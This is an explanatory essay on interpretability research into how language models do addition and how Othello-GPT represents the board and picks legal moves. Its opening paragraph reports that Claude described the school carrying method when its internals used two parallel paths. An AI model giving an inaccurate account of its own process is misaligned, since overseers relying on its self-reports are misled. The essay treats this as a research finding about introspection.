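Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a comparable split in Claude. For 36 + 59, one path combines rough values of the operands and gets a result near 92. Another uses the final 6 and 9 to find that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That explanation is common in training text, but it doesn't match the two paths. A model's own description is therefore poor evidence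 of which method it uses.

The two paths are enough because only one of any M consecutive whole numbers has a given remainder after division by M. Two different numbers with the same remainder differ by at least M. If an estimate of 92 is off by less than 5, the number must be between 88 and 96, and only 95 ends in 5.

The Chinese remainder theorem extends this to several divisors. If no two divisors share a factor other than 1, and their product is N, the remainders together identify one number among any N consecutive whole numbers. *Ozaki Scheme II Is Fast on CPUs Too* (2026), a paper about fast matrix multiplication, gives an example with the divisors 5, 7 and 9, whose product is 315. The remainders 0, 3 and 1 identify 10 among the whole numbers from −157 to 157.

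Base-ten periods are less efficient because the remainders for 2 and 5 already fix the last digit, so the remainder for 10 adds nothing. A model that uses only these three short periods must still narrow the number down to a range of ten consecutive numbers, which is why the earlier example of 226 − 68 needed two overlapping ranges.

Computer engineers use remainders because each one can be added separately. *A Reconfigurable and Representation-Adaptive ISA-Based Architecture for Efficient DNN Acceleration* (2026), a chip-design paper, notes that this avoids long chains of carries but makes division and comparison harder. That may be part of why the helix explains addition and subtraction better than division.

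### The small networks behind the Clock

The Clock began as an explanation of much smaller networks. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder of a sum after division by a fixed number, as a clock face does with hours. The networks placed each number on several circles and appeared to add angles on each. Beckmann and Queloz explain that the circles turn at different speeds and work in parallel. A wrong answer may score well on one circle but is unlikely to score well on all of them.

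Zhong and colleagues (2023) then described a second solution, which they named the "Pizza". A Pizza network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The average lies on the line halfway between the two angles, so its direction depends on the sum. But when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, the average falls near the centre, which leaves a weak signal. Zhong and colleagues found that training settings determined which solution a network learned, and that one network could contain both.

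Later work suggests that the two solutions are much more alike than they seemed. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and plain feed-forward networks with one to four layers, and argue that all of them use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. In addition modulo 66, a neuron with a period of 6 can respond to all answers with a given remainder after division by 6, which form an exact group because 6 divides 66. No such group exists modulo 67, because 67 is prime, but a neuron can still respond to answers that are close together on its own circle, and more weakly to those further away. Each circle gives a rough indication of the answer, and the network adds these indications together.

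The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of n. For m circles with randomly chosen frequencies, McCracken and colleagues prove that the right answer beats every wrong answer by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

Each circle contributes at most 1 to a score. For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 4.6, so five circles give a lead of more than 0.5 at least nine times in ten. This is consistent with the three to eight frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found in their networks. McCracken and colleagues found that networks trained with n = 66 preferred frequencies that produce exact groups, as expected if the networks were approximating the theorem.

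In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reanalysed two trained networks published by Zhong and colleagues, one labelled a Clock and the other a Pizza. They found that the inputs to the first-layer neurons formed the same disc in both, the shape that results from adding two points on a circle, and concluded that the pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

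This weakens the case for a Clock in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark inferred the Clock mainly from the model's code for the sum, and small networks can produce a correct code without the Clock's multiplication of angles. The finding does less to weaken the broader claim that GPT-J adds by a regular geometric method, because the small networks also use one.

### Heuristic neurons as parts of the circles

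Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, come closest to testing both accounts on the same neurons. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers, rather than rotating around a circle of twelve months.

The evidence comes from moving activations between prompts. The researchers trained a search procedure to find small sets of directions in the residual stream that hold the inputs and the result. They then copied the result directions from the months question into an ordinary addition prompt. In over 60% of cases the model gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100 (14 or 114), and it never answered with a month. A code made of circles whose periods all divide 100 would confuse these two answers if nothing else indicated the hundreds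 digit.

Most of the addition takes place in the feed-forward part of layer 18. Feucht and colleagues looked there for neurons whose output vectors point along the result directions, and found 28, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%, and that loss was mostly on sums with two large operands, which suggests that the search missed some neurons with long periods.

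The 28 neurons form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group responds periodically to the sum and writes to a circle with the same period. In the group for period 2, for example, one neuron responds when an even and an odd number are added, and another when two even numbers are added. Without these two neurons, the model gave more probability to answers near the correct one but with the wrong parity.

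Many of these neurons would look like heuristics if examined individually, but each group as a whole performs modular addition. The output vectors of a group's neurons point in different directions around the group's circle. Scaled by the neurons' activations, they add up to a vector that points at the correct remainder. For 18 + 4, the summed vectors for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 point at 0, 2, 2 and 2, the remainders when 22 is divided by each period. The contributions can still be added in any order, as in a bag of heuristics.

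*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post from Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, compares the result to a system for calculating with remainders, except that the divisors share factors. The resulting redundancy probably helps with precision. For example, 16 and 17 are close together on the circle for 100 but on opposite sides of the circle for 2.

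The paper also hints at how the model could do the missing multiplication. A neuron in Llama computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. In the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one sum to read the first operand and the other to read the second, so they could form the products in the angle-addition identities. But in ordinary addition, the task that matters most here, all 28 read both operands through both sums, so the evidence is weakest there.

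The neurons that Nikankin and colleagues labelled in Llama3-8B could be taking their input from such circles. A neuron that responds most strongly to one point on the circle for 10, and is inactive below a threshold, would get a label such as "result ends in 8". On the circle for 100, a neuron centred on 65 with a wider response would cover results from 150 to 180. It would also cover results from 50 to 80 unless the linear part of the code suppressed them. Its activation plot would show whether it responds to those results too. The neuron that responds when the second operand leaves a remainder between 5 and 25 after division by 50 seems to take its input from a circle with period 50. More direct evidence comes from GPT-J, where Kantamneni and Tegmark found that neurons that respond periodically to the sum often raise and lower the logits with the same period.

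If remainder neurons read base-ten circles, they should track remainders for divisors such as 2, 5 and 10, but not 3 or 7. Arora and colleagues looked for neurons that track the remainder of a sum for each divisor from 2 to 10. They found several for 10, one each for 2 and 5, and none for divisors that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7. This fits the geometric account, but a bag of rules learned from decimal text would probably also favour last digits.

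Other neurons, such as the subtraction neuron for multiples of 8, fit the circles badly. No period in the base-ten scheme gives multiples of 8, and the three numbers this neuron raises most (192, 384 and 288) are also multiples of 96, so it looks more like a memorised association. Neurons for identical operands, or for division results of 1, 2, 7 or 8, have no obvious place in the scheme either.

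### What would separate the accounts

Nikankin and colleagues call Fourier features "only a partial view" of arithmetic in their reply to Zhou and colleagues. They object that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned their model on addition, and that many other features and heuristics contribute across the four operations. The first objection is now much weaker, because Kantamneni and Tegmark later found the same periods in models that weren't fine-tuned on arithmetic, as did Feucht and colleagues. The second still holds, because the work on circles is mainly about addition, and the helix does worst relative to the principal components on multiplication and division.

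Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about which calculations each description fits. For addition of small numbers, the range and remainder heuristics are plausibly what a geometric code looks like when neurons are examined one at a time. For division, a collection of special cases remains the better description. Naganna and colleagues list heuristics, two paths and geometric codes as alternative explanations of arithmetic, but a single model could use all three. Whether the geometric part counts as an algorithm depends on a general question that a later section discusses.

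Researchers also disagree about which geometry is right. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) reports a separate circle for each digit in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. On that view, 49 and 50 differ in both digits, whereas on a circle with period 100 they are neighbours. *Modular Arithmetic* likewise finds largely distinct sets of neurons for each digit position in Llama 3 8B, but those sets include an average of 60% of the neurons in the relevant layers. Feucht and colleagues find only 28 neurons in one layer, partly because they select neurons differently. They require a neuron's output vector to point along the result directions, while *Modular Arithmetic* counts any neuron whose activity distinguishes digits. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, extend the geometric approach to sums of three ten-digit numbers and treat carry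 errors as errors in a continuous quantity.

Researchers could compare the accounts by replacing the important neurons' activations with each account's predictions and measuring accuracy on the same sums. The wave formulas for GPT-J preserved about 75% of performance. The heuristic labels have no comparable figure, because they specify when a neuron should respond but not how strongly.

Another test would be to edit a circle directly. If the model uses one regular method, moving the code one step around the circle for 10 should change the last digit by one for every pair of operands, whereas if it relies on many local rules, the edit should work only for some operands. So far the results are mixed. Edits to the digit circles in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B often change the number accurately. But the neuron edits that Du and colleagues made to last digits worked much better for some pairs of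 digits than for others. Feucht and colleagues could set the sum to a chosen value in all their tasks, but only after enlarging the circles to ten times their natural size. Later layers probably also use other information about the sum, which circles of normal size do not override.

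## How does Othello-GPT track the board and choose legal moves?

Othello-GPT predicts legal moves almost without error, though its input is only a list of moves and doesn't show which discs are flipped. Researchers have found an accurate record of the board in its activations. The model seems to build this record and choose moves from it using many narrow rules that each concern only a few squares.

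The model has eight layers, which most of these studies number from 0 to 7. Its residual stream has 512 numbers at each position, and each layer's feed-forward part has 2,048 neurons. Its vocabulary is the 60 squares that are empty at the start of a game. Most of the findings below concern the synthetic version, which trained on 20 million games.

### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues first checked that the model had not just memorised games. They chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy of the model without any games that began with it. This copy still predicted legal moves almost perfectly in unseen test games.

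They then trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, compared with 27% to 29% on an untrained network. The error rate of nonlinear probes, each a small network with one hidden layer, fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh. The same nonlinear probes got about 26% of squares wrong on an untrained network, so their accuracy on Othello-GPT did not come just from computing the board from traces of the moves.

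The failure of linear probes was odd, because a neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream and can most easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* explains that the model codes discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of whoever moves next, rather than as black or white. Nanda found this while examining a neuron in layer 5. With Black to move, the neuron responded when D1 was white and E2 was black. With White to move, it responded when the two colors were swapped. In both cases D1 belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move.

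A linear probe cannot read whether a disc is black or white from this coding. Suppose one direction in the residual stream has the value +1 when the disc on D4 belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. With Black to move, +1 means the disc is black, but one move later, with White to move, +1 means it is white. To recover the colour, a probe would have to multiply this value by another that records whose turn it is. A small nonlinear network can do this, but a linear probe cannot, because it only computes a weighted sum of its inputs.

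In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes with the new labels and compared them with the older ones. The table shows the percentage of squares each probe classified correctly, by layer.

| Layer | Black or white, linear probe | Black or white, nonlinear probe | Mine or yours, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
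| 0 | 62.2 | – | 90.9 |
| 1 | 74.8 | 88.6 | 94.8 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 93.3 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 96.3 | 98.3 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 97.5 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 74.9 | 98.3 | 99.4 |
| 6 | 74.8 | 98.7 | 99.6 |
| 7 | 74.4 | 98.3 | 99.5 |

With the right labels, the linear probe is more accurate than the nonlinear one at every layer with scores for both. Accuracy rises gradually over several layers, so no single layer computes the whole board.

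A probe's high score means little if simple guessing does nearly as well. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes measuring how much of the gap a probe closes between a floor, the score that simple facts about the input already allow, and a ceiling, the score that the full input allows. Nanda and colleagues report one possible floor, the 61.8% accuracy of guessing each square's most common occupant at that point in a game. The best linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closes about 99% of the gap between that floor and a perfect score, and the best one for black and white closes about 35%. This floor is lenient because it ignores which moves the players made in a particular game. When Garg checked several well-known probing claims against what the input text alone predicts, some held up, but the text largely explained the others.

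The model could also hold several copies of the board, and a probe might find one that later layers don't use. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested for extra copies at the end of layer 5. For each square, they removed the two directions that a probe with 99.4% accuracy relied on and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was right 33% of the time, no better than guessing among three options. The model therefore has no second linear copy of the board at that layer, although this test would miss a nonlinear one.

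### Changing the board inside the model

Li and colleagues tested whether the model uses the board by editing one square at a time, adjusting the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output changed. They then compared the model's top N predictions with the N legal moves on the altered board, counting both the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it included.

Without the edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors measured against the altered board. With the edit, the average fell to 0.12. Li and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The model cannot have learned the legal moves on those boards from examples.

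Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with simple addition. To turn a disc from yours to mine, they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the stream:

x′ = x + αp

Here x is the residual stream, p is the probe's direction and α sets the size of the push. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. A push towards "empty" erased a disc in the same way.

Both groups got the best results by editing several layers. When Li and colleagues changed a disc in one layer, the next layer sometimes changed it back. This would make sense if several layers add evidence about the colour of each square, because the layers after the edit would still add evidence from the real game. Nanda and colleagues also suggest that the model may repair damage to its own calculations, as some language models do.

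Li and colleagues used the same edits to find out which squares matter for a prediction, changing each square in turn and measuring how far the probability of the model's top predicted move fell. In the synthetic model, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship model, many other squares mattered too, presumably because expert players choose moves for strategic reasons. Probes also recovered the board less accurately from the championship model, and the best nonlinear probe got 9.4% of squares wrong.

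### Seven other models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested whether other networks learn the same thing. They trained seven language models (GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on Othello games. Some, but not all, had previously been trained on ordinary text. After training on all the synthetic games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%.

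Yuan and Søgaard compared the models' representations by fitting a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's and measuring how closely the mapped activations matched the second model's. For seven pairs of models on synthetic games, the similarity ranged from 74% to 93% when they paired the activations position by position, and from 73% to 97% when the method inferred the pairing.

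This seems to be weaker evidence for a board representation than the earlier probes, though Yuan and Søgaard consider it stronger. The comparison used models trained on only 20,000 games, which predicted illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time on synthetic games. Models that play this badly probably don't have an accurate board, so some of the similarity must come from something simpler, such as a record of which squares players have already used. The comparison also included no edits to a board. The error rates do show that many kinds of transformer can learn legal play from moves alone.

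### How the model knows which squares are empty

None of this explains how the model computes the board from a list of moves. In the summer of 2024, a research project tried to reverse-engineer that step and the later step from the board to legal moves. Its findings are the main evidence that Othello-GPT uses a bag of heuristics.

Empty squares are easy to track because a square stays occupied once a player has moved there, so the model only has to record which moves have occurred. One of the project's working notes, *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, traces how the model does this in layer 0. For each of the 60 playable squares, the layer has one neuron that activates exactly when a player moves there and shifts the residual stream away from representing the square as empty.

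That covers only the latest move, so attention heads have to bring in the earlier ones. One head carries forward the previous move, and another the move before that. Other heads attend to all the earlier moves of one player or the other and probably carry forward the remaining moves, though the note doesn't trace them in detail. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy at the start of layer 0 and 98.9% after that layer's attention.

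This mechanism is the same for every square. Disc colours are much harder to track, because a single move can flip discs in eight directions and the same disc can flip repeatedly.

### A rule for A4, B4, C4 and D4

A second note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one colour rule from start to finish. The rule covers four squares in a line, from A4 at the edge to D4 in the centre. If a player has just moved at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the model shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

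The rule is often correct because a disc played on A4 can flip the discs next to it in that line. The other player moves next, and from that player's point of view the flipped discs are now the opponent's. The rule doesn't check whether D4 is occupied, presumably because D4 is one of the four squares occupied from the start.

Four steps in the first two layers carry out the rule. The label L0N260 means neuron 260 in layer 0.

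1. When a player moves at A4, the detector neuron for that square, L0N260, becomes active and pushes L1N421 to become active too.
2. If an earlier move was at B4, three attention heads in layer 0 carry a signal from that move to the current position, and the signal keeps L0N377 inactive.
3. If there was no earlier move at B4, L0N377 becomes active and holds L1N421 back.
4. If nothing holds L1N421 back, it becomes active and writes "theirs" for B4, C4 and D4 into the residual stream.

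The model must have a similar check for C4, but the note doesn't trace it.

The rule is incomplete because it depends on whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not on the colours of the discs there. A move at A4 may be legal only because it outflanks discs along the edge or on a diagonal, in which case the discs on B4 and C4 don't flip. If those discs belong to the player who moves next, the label "theirs" is wrong.

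In 37 of the 50 games examined, B4 and C4 were both "theirs" after the move at A4, as the rule predicts. In six others, at least one of the two squares was empty, and the neuron correctly stayed inactive. In the remaining seven, at least one was "mine", but the neuron became active anyway. The rule was therefore wrong in seven of the 44 games in which it applied, or about one in six.

Later layers corrected all seven errors. The probe settled on the right colour in layer 1 in one game, in layer 3 in four games and in layer 4 in two. Before that, it had given the wrong colour a probability above 80% in five of the games, and its prediction had been uncertain in the other two. In two of the five, the wrong colour already appeared in layer 0, before L1N421 can have any effect, so other parts of the model must also have contributed to the error.

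When one rule is wrong in a certain position, other rules usually correct it, so knowing about the wrong rule isn't enough to predict an illegal move. We would also need to know whether the corrections are missing, too weak or too late.

The rule also only partly explains why the model assigns C4 the right colour. In the game that led the researchers to the rule, the model's representation of C4 was ambiguous after layer 0 and became "theirs" in layer 1. The neuron L1N421 supplied about 37% of that change, and the move at A4 accounted for about 60% of the neuron's activation, so the note estimates that the rule explains 20% to 25% of the change. Two more neurons in layer 1 supplied another 30%, and both also push several squares in the same line towards "theirs".

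The same rule doesn't apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board, so the model needs other neurons for those. The project's members suspect that it computes every square's colour by adding up many rules like this one. They point out that its internal record of a square often switches back and forth in layers 0 to 4, as it would if imperfect rules were pushing the sum in opposite directions. But they traced only one colour rule in full, and they could not rule out that the model also has a succinct algorithm.

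*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) finds that the directions of probes for different squares share structure. It also notes that using a separate probe for each square ignores the distinction between squares and colours. Othello-GPT could therefore represent the board in a fairly regular format even if it computes the board state with local rules.

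### From the board to legal moves

The 2024 project used the term "board pattern" for any line that makes a move legal. Such a line has an empty square at one end, one of the player's own discs at the other, and only opposing discs between them. For example, one pattern makes G1 legal with one opposing disc between G1 and the player's disc, and another makes it legal with two. The board has 1,036 patterns.

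The researchers treated each neuron as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds a threshold. They looked for neurons that were on exactly when the board contained one of a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. They scored each neuron by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. On 60,000 board positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99, where 1 is perfect.

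Pattern neurons in layers 4 to 6 with scores above 0.99 covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns, and those with scores above 0.9 covered 90.6%. The real coverage is probably higher, because counting the possible lines on an eight-by-eight board gives 1,036 only if the count includes 76 patterns for moves on the four central squares, which are never empty. Of the 960 patterns that could make a real move legal, the same neurons would cover about 81% at the 0.99 threshold and 98% at the 0.9 threshold.

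This is close to a complete list of special cases. A bag of heuristics could in principle be exactly right in this part of the model, because the board has a limited number of lines and a separate detector for each would be enough.

Ablating the pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the move they detect by an average of 1.5% and changed the probability of other moves by only 0.03%. The effect is small, probably because other neurons detect the same or overlapping patterns.

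Ablating pattern neurons in layer 7 instead raised the probability of the move by an average of 15%. These neurons detect that a move is legal and push its score down. The project's members think this results from training on random games. Every legal move was equally likely in those games, so the best prediction gives all of them the same probability. For example, a square that is legal along three lines might get three boosts from earlier layers, and the last layer would have to reduce its score to match the others.

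Other neurons, which the researchers called clock neurons, become active at a certain stage of the game, largely regardless of the moves played. The move number helps predict which moves are legal, because nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves, while corners and edges are often legal near the end. The neurons seem to get the move number from the model's encoding of each token's position in the sequence. How later layers use it is still unclear.

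Othello-GPT also shows signs of using a cruder rule that favours empty squares next to an occupied one. When the researchers converted the residual stream into predictions after each layer, the scores of legal moves rose gradually and those of illegal moves fell. Among the illegal moves, empty squares next to an occupied square scored higher than the rest. An occupied neighbour is necessary for a legal move but not sufficient, so this looks like a heuristic that later rules refine.

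### Describing neurons with decision trees

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. They trained a decision tree for each neuron to predict the neuron's activation from facts about the board. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is D1 theirs?", with a prediction at the end of each path. The questions could be about the occupant of any square, the latest move or the discs it had flipped. They limited each path to four questions and trained the trees on positions from 6,000 games.

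The paths in each tree that end in a high activation give a readable description of when the neuron is active. For example, a neuron might be active if C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine, or if some other combination holds. The trees predicted activations better than a weighted sum of the same facts did. In layer 5, they explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

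To test the descriptions, Singh and colleagues replaced these well-described neurons with the outputs of their trees, one layer after another. The model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the neurons or set them to their average activations, its accuracy fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute to predicting legal moves.

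A second experiment tested individual rules. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that each make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and one on a row or column. They picked one at random as the target and set every neuron whose tree responded to it to zero. They compared positions where only the target pattern made the move legal with positions where only the other pattern, the control, did. If the descriptions are right, zeroing the neurons should lower the move's probability much more in the target positions.

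| Effect on the move's probability | Target pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| All 60 squares: average fall | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| All 60 squares: below 1% of its original value | 5.8% of positions | 1.5% of positions |
| All 60 squares: below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| 48 outer squares: average fall | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| 48 outer squares: below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.76% |
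| 48 outer squares: below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The outer squares exclude the 12 around the four central ones, where the neurons seem to overlap more in function. On the outer squares, cases where the ablation nearly eliminated the move were ten times as common in target positions as in control positions. This is good evidence that the neurons do what their trees describe.

The descriptions also leave a lot out. Even on the outer squares, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability in about two-thirds of the target positions. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model must have other ways of predicting these moves.

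The trees work best in layers 5 and 6, but more than half the neurons in layer 5 also remain without a good description. Some of these neurons may follow rules that are too long for the trees, so they aren't necessarily part of a hidden algorithm. A tree can check only four conditions on any path, but a pattern with three opposing discs has five: the square must be empty, three discs must be theirs and the next must be mine. By the same count of lines as before, about 42% of patterns have at least three opposing discs, although these are less common in play than shorter ones.

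Other neurons may respond to quantities that vary continuously, or may only make sense as part of a group. In arithmetic, neurons that looked like separate heuristics turned out to form groups that add numbers represented on circles. The trees cover one neuron at a time, so they would miss such groups, and they leave out the attention heads. The 913 neurons therefore show that rules account for much of the computation in layer 5, but not how orderly the rest of the model is.

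In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) trained linear probes on the residual stream after layer 5 to tell whether a move was legal. The probes separated legal from illegal moves accurately. They also distinguished three kinds of illegal move: those on an occupied square, those that outflank nothing, and those that only the opponent could make. They performed worst at telling legal moves from moves on occupied squares. Like the board probes, they show what information is available after layer 5, but not how the model computed it.

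### Evidence for more general mechanisms

Some findings are harder to explain with separate local rules. In 2025, Jim Maar found attention circuits that copy a square's colour from earlier moves, and flips that no simple rule for a neuron explains. Singh and colleagues accept that these circuits are not rule-based by their definition, and that their trees cannot describe them.

Copying is a sensible method because a typical move leaves most discs unchanged. But under the mine-and-yours coding, a disc that was "mine" one move ago is "yours" now unless it flipped. A circuit that copies from the previous move therefore has to reverse the label, while one that copies from two moves ago does not. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that suit this task because they attend only to every other move.

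The model also records which discs the latest move flipped. Nanda and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect these discs, and its F1 score rose from 0.75 in layer 0 to 0.97 in layer 5. When they subtracted the probe's "flipped" direction for one of the discs, the model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal if that disc had not flipped. The average number of errors, counted against those legal moves, fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

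A person usually follows a game by starting with the opening position and updating the board after each move, including the flipped discs. This method needs no special rule for A4. Othello-GPT cannot do this for a whole game, because a game can have 60 moves and the model has only eight layers. Nanda points out that it has to compute the boards after every move in parallel. Over a few layers, however, it could copy a partly computed board from an earlier move and correct it. The most plausible account therefore combines local rules, such as the one for A4, with copying that works in much the same way for every square.

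The model doesn't always finish working out the board before it chooses moves. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which the probe classified all 64 squares correctly, and the earliest layer at which the model's top predictions were all legal moves. From about move 30 onwards, the predictions were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the board was correct, and this became more common towards the end of the game. It still happened when the researchers checked only the squares that made each move legal.

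Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the model may be able to use simpler clues, such as which squares are empty and what surrounds them. But it still uses its internal board. When Nanda and colleagues edited that board after move 30, the average number of errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. The model seems to have at least two ways to find a legal move in the second half of the game, only one of which requires an accurate internal board.

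### How local rules can produce a readable board

The evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board is compatible with the evidence that it uses local rules, because they concern different stages of the same calculation. When neuron L1N421 is active, it adds a vector that points towards "theirs" for three squares. Other neurons and attention heads add vectors along the same directions, and some of these are wrong. A probe reads only the total, so it will be accurate if the contributions usually add up to the right colours. It would be equally accurate if a short general procedure had produced the same total.

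The editing experiments test the next stage, in which the model uses the computed board to find legal moves. An edit changes the colour that the model has computed for a square, and the later layers then find the moves that are legal on the new board. They do this well even on boards that no game can reach, which suggests that the rules from board to move cover nearly every case. This is not very surprising, because there are only 960 patterns to detect.

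Editing Othello-GPT's internal board cannot test how the model computes the board from the moves, because the edit overrides the result of that computation. There are far too many possible games for the model to have a separate rule for each sequence of moves, and the one colour rule that researchers have traced in full ignores the colours that decide whether it is right. A model like this could represent the board very accurately in ordinary games but wrongly after an unusual series of flips. The theorems about competent agents concern knowledge of how actions change states, and in Othello-GPT that knowledge would have to be in the computation of the board from the moves.

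## Is a large set of local rules different from an algorithm?

Researchers on the 2024 Othello project suspect that Othello-GPT is a bag of heuristics, because they examined many parts of the model and each had a narrow function. One objection is that a fast parallel circuit for an algorithm also has many narrow parts. For example, a circuit that adds binary numbers in a few steps consists of many simple detectors, none of which can do the addition by itself.

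### Inside a parallel adder

In the column method, each column has to wait for the carry from the one before. A carry-lookahead adder avoids the wait by computing every carry directly from the input. Take numbers from 0 to 7, written with three binary digits. Columns 0, 1 and 2 are worth 1, 2 and 4. For each column i, the circuit computes two facts from the digits aᵢ and bᵢ:

gᵢ = aᵢ AND bᵢ (both digits are 1, so the column generates a carry)

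pᵢ = aᵢ XOR bᵢ (exactly one digit is 1, so the column passes on any carry it receives)

It then computes all the carries at once:

c₁ = g₀

c₂ = g₁ OR (p₁ AND g₀)

c₃ = g₂ OR (p₂ AND g₁) OR (p₂ AND p₁ AND g₀)

Each of the last three digits of the sum is pᵢ XOR cᵢ, with c₀ = 0, and the first digit, in the eights place, is c₃. For 3 + 5, or 011 + 101 in binary, column 0 generates a carry and columns 1 and 2 pass it on. So c₁, c₂ and c₃ are all 1, the last three digits are 0, and the result is 1000, or 8.

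Suppose a researcher found this circuit inside a network, without knowing what it was, and recorded which of the 64 possible sums activated each part of c₃.

| Part of c₃ | Active when | Sums |
|---|---|---|
| g₂ | Both numbers are at least 4 | 16 |
| p₂ AND g₁ | One number is 2 or 3 and the other is 6 or 7 | 8 |
| p₂ AND p₁ AND g₀ | The numbers are 1 and 7, or 3 and 5 | 4 |

The first part looks like a range heuristic and the last like a short list of memorised pairs, but the three parts never overlap, and together they cover exactly the 28 sums with an answer of 8 or more. They also follow from the single rule that a column sends out a carry if it generates one, or if an earlier column generates one and every column after it, through this one, passes it on. A 64-column version needs 2,080 such parts but no more steps, if each gate can take any number of inputs.

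The same is true of a program that checks for legal Othello moves. Its source code might be a few nested loops over squares and directions, but a record of the processor's steps would be a long series of local checks. If the checks all ran at once, as they would in a transformer, they would not even have an order. So Othello-GPT's narrow neurons are compatible with an algorithm, although they are not evidence for one.

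### Rules with a short description

A similar problem arises in circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that studies such circuits. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so the three-digit adder cannot add four-digit numbers. Solving a task at every size takes a family of circuits, one for each size, and in principle these could have nothing in common. Some families can even "solve" the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no program can answer in general. In such a family, the circuit for size n has the right answer for program number n wired into it.

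Theorists exclude such families by requiring uniformity, which means that a single program can print the family's circuit for any size. By this definition, an algorithm is a single finite description that covers the circuits of every size. The lookahead adder qualifies because the carry rule specifies how to build an adder for any number of columns.

The definition doesn't transfer directly to a trained network, because the network has only one size and a program can print any single circuit by storing all of it. A workable test is whether a description much shorter than the list of rules could generate the list. A set of 262 digit rules for two-digit sums passes, since a few lines of code could print both it and the three-digit version. The 262 rules can't add three-digit numbers themselves, but every fixed circuit has some limit on the length of its input.

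Othello-GPT's method for tracking empty squares also passes, because each square has a neuron that does the same job. The lines that make a move legal pass too, because the outflanking rule generates all of them. The model's use of separate neurons for different lines doesn't count against an algorithm, because a feed-forward layer cannot loop over the squares, so even a hand-designed network would need separate detectors.

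If the detectors worked better in some places than in others, that would be evidence against an algorithm. Singh and colleagues found that ablations were less selective near the centre of the board, which could be a sign of this, but the neurons there could also overlap more in function. There is less evidence on disc colours, because researchers have traced only one rule in full. In arithmetic, the neurons with periods of 2, 5 and 10 fit one formula, but a division neuron for the answers 1, 2, 7 and 8 seems to need a separate rule.

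There is some reason to expect detectors to vary in accuracy, because training provides only examples, never the general rule, and adjusts each detector mainly on the examples where it matters. Comparing accuracy on common and rare lines would help show how the model learned its detectors. Detectors learned one by one should be less accurate on rare lines, whereas detectors that all come from one general method should be about equally accurate on both.

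### Sixty moves and eight layers

Othello-GPT cannot simply update the board after every move because, as Beckmann and Queloz explain, an attention head can draw on earlier positions only at its own depth in the network. For example, a head in layer 3 cannot use what layer 5 computed at an earlier position.

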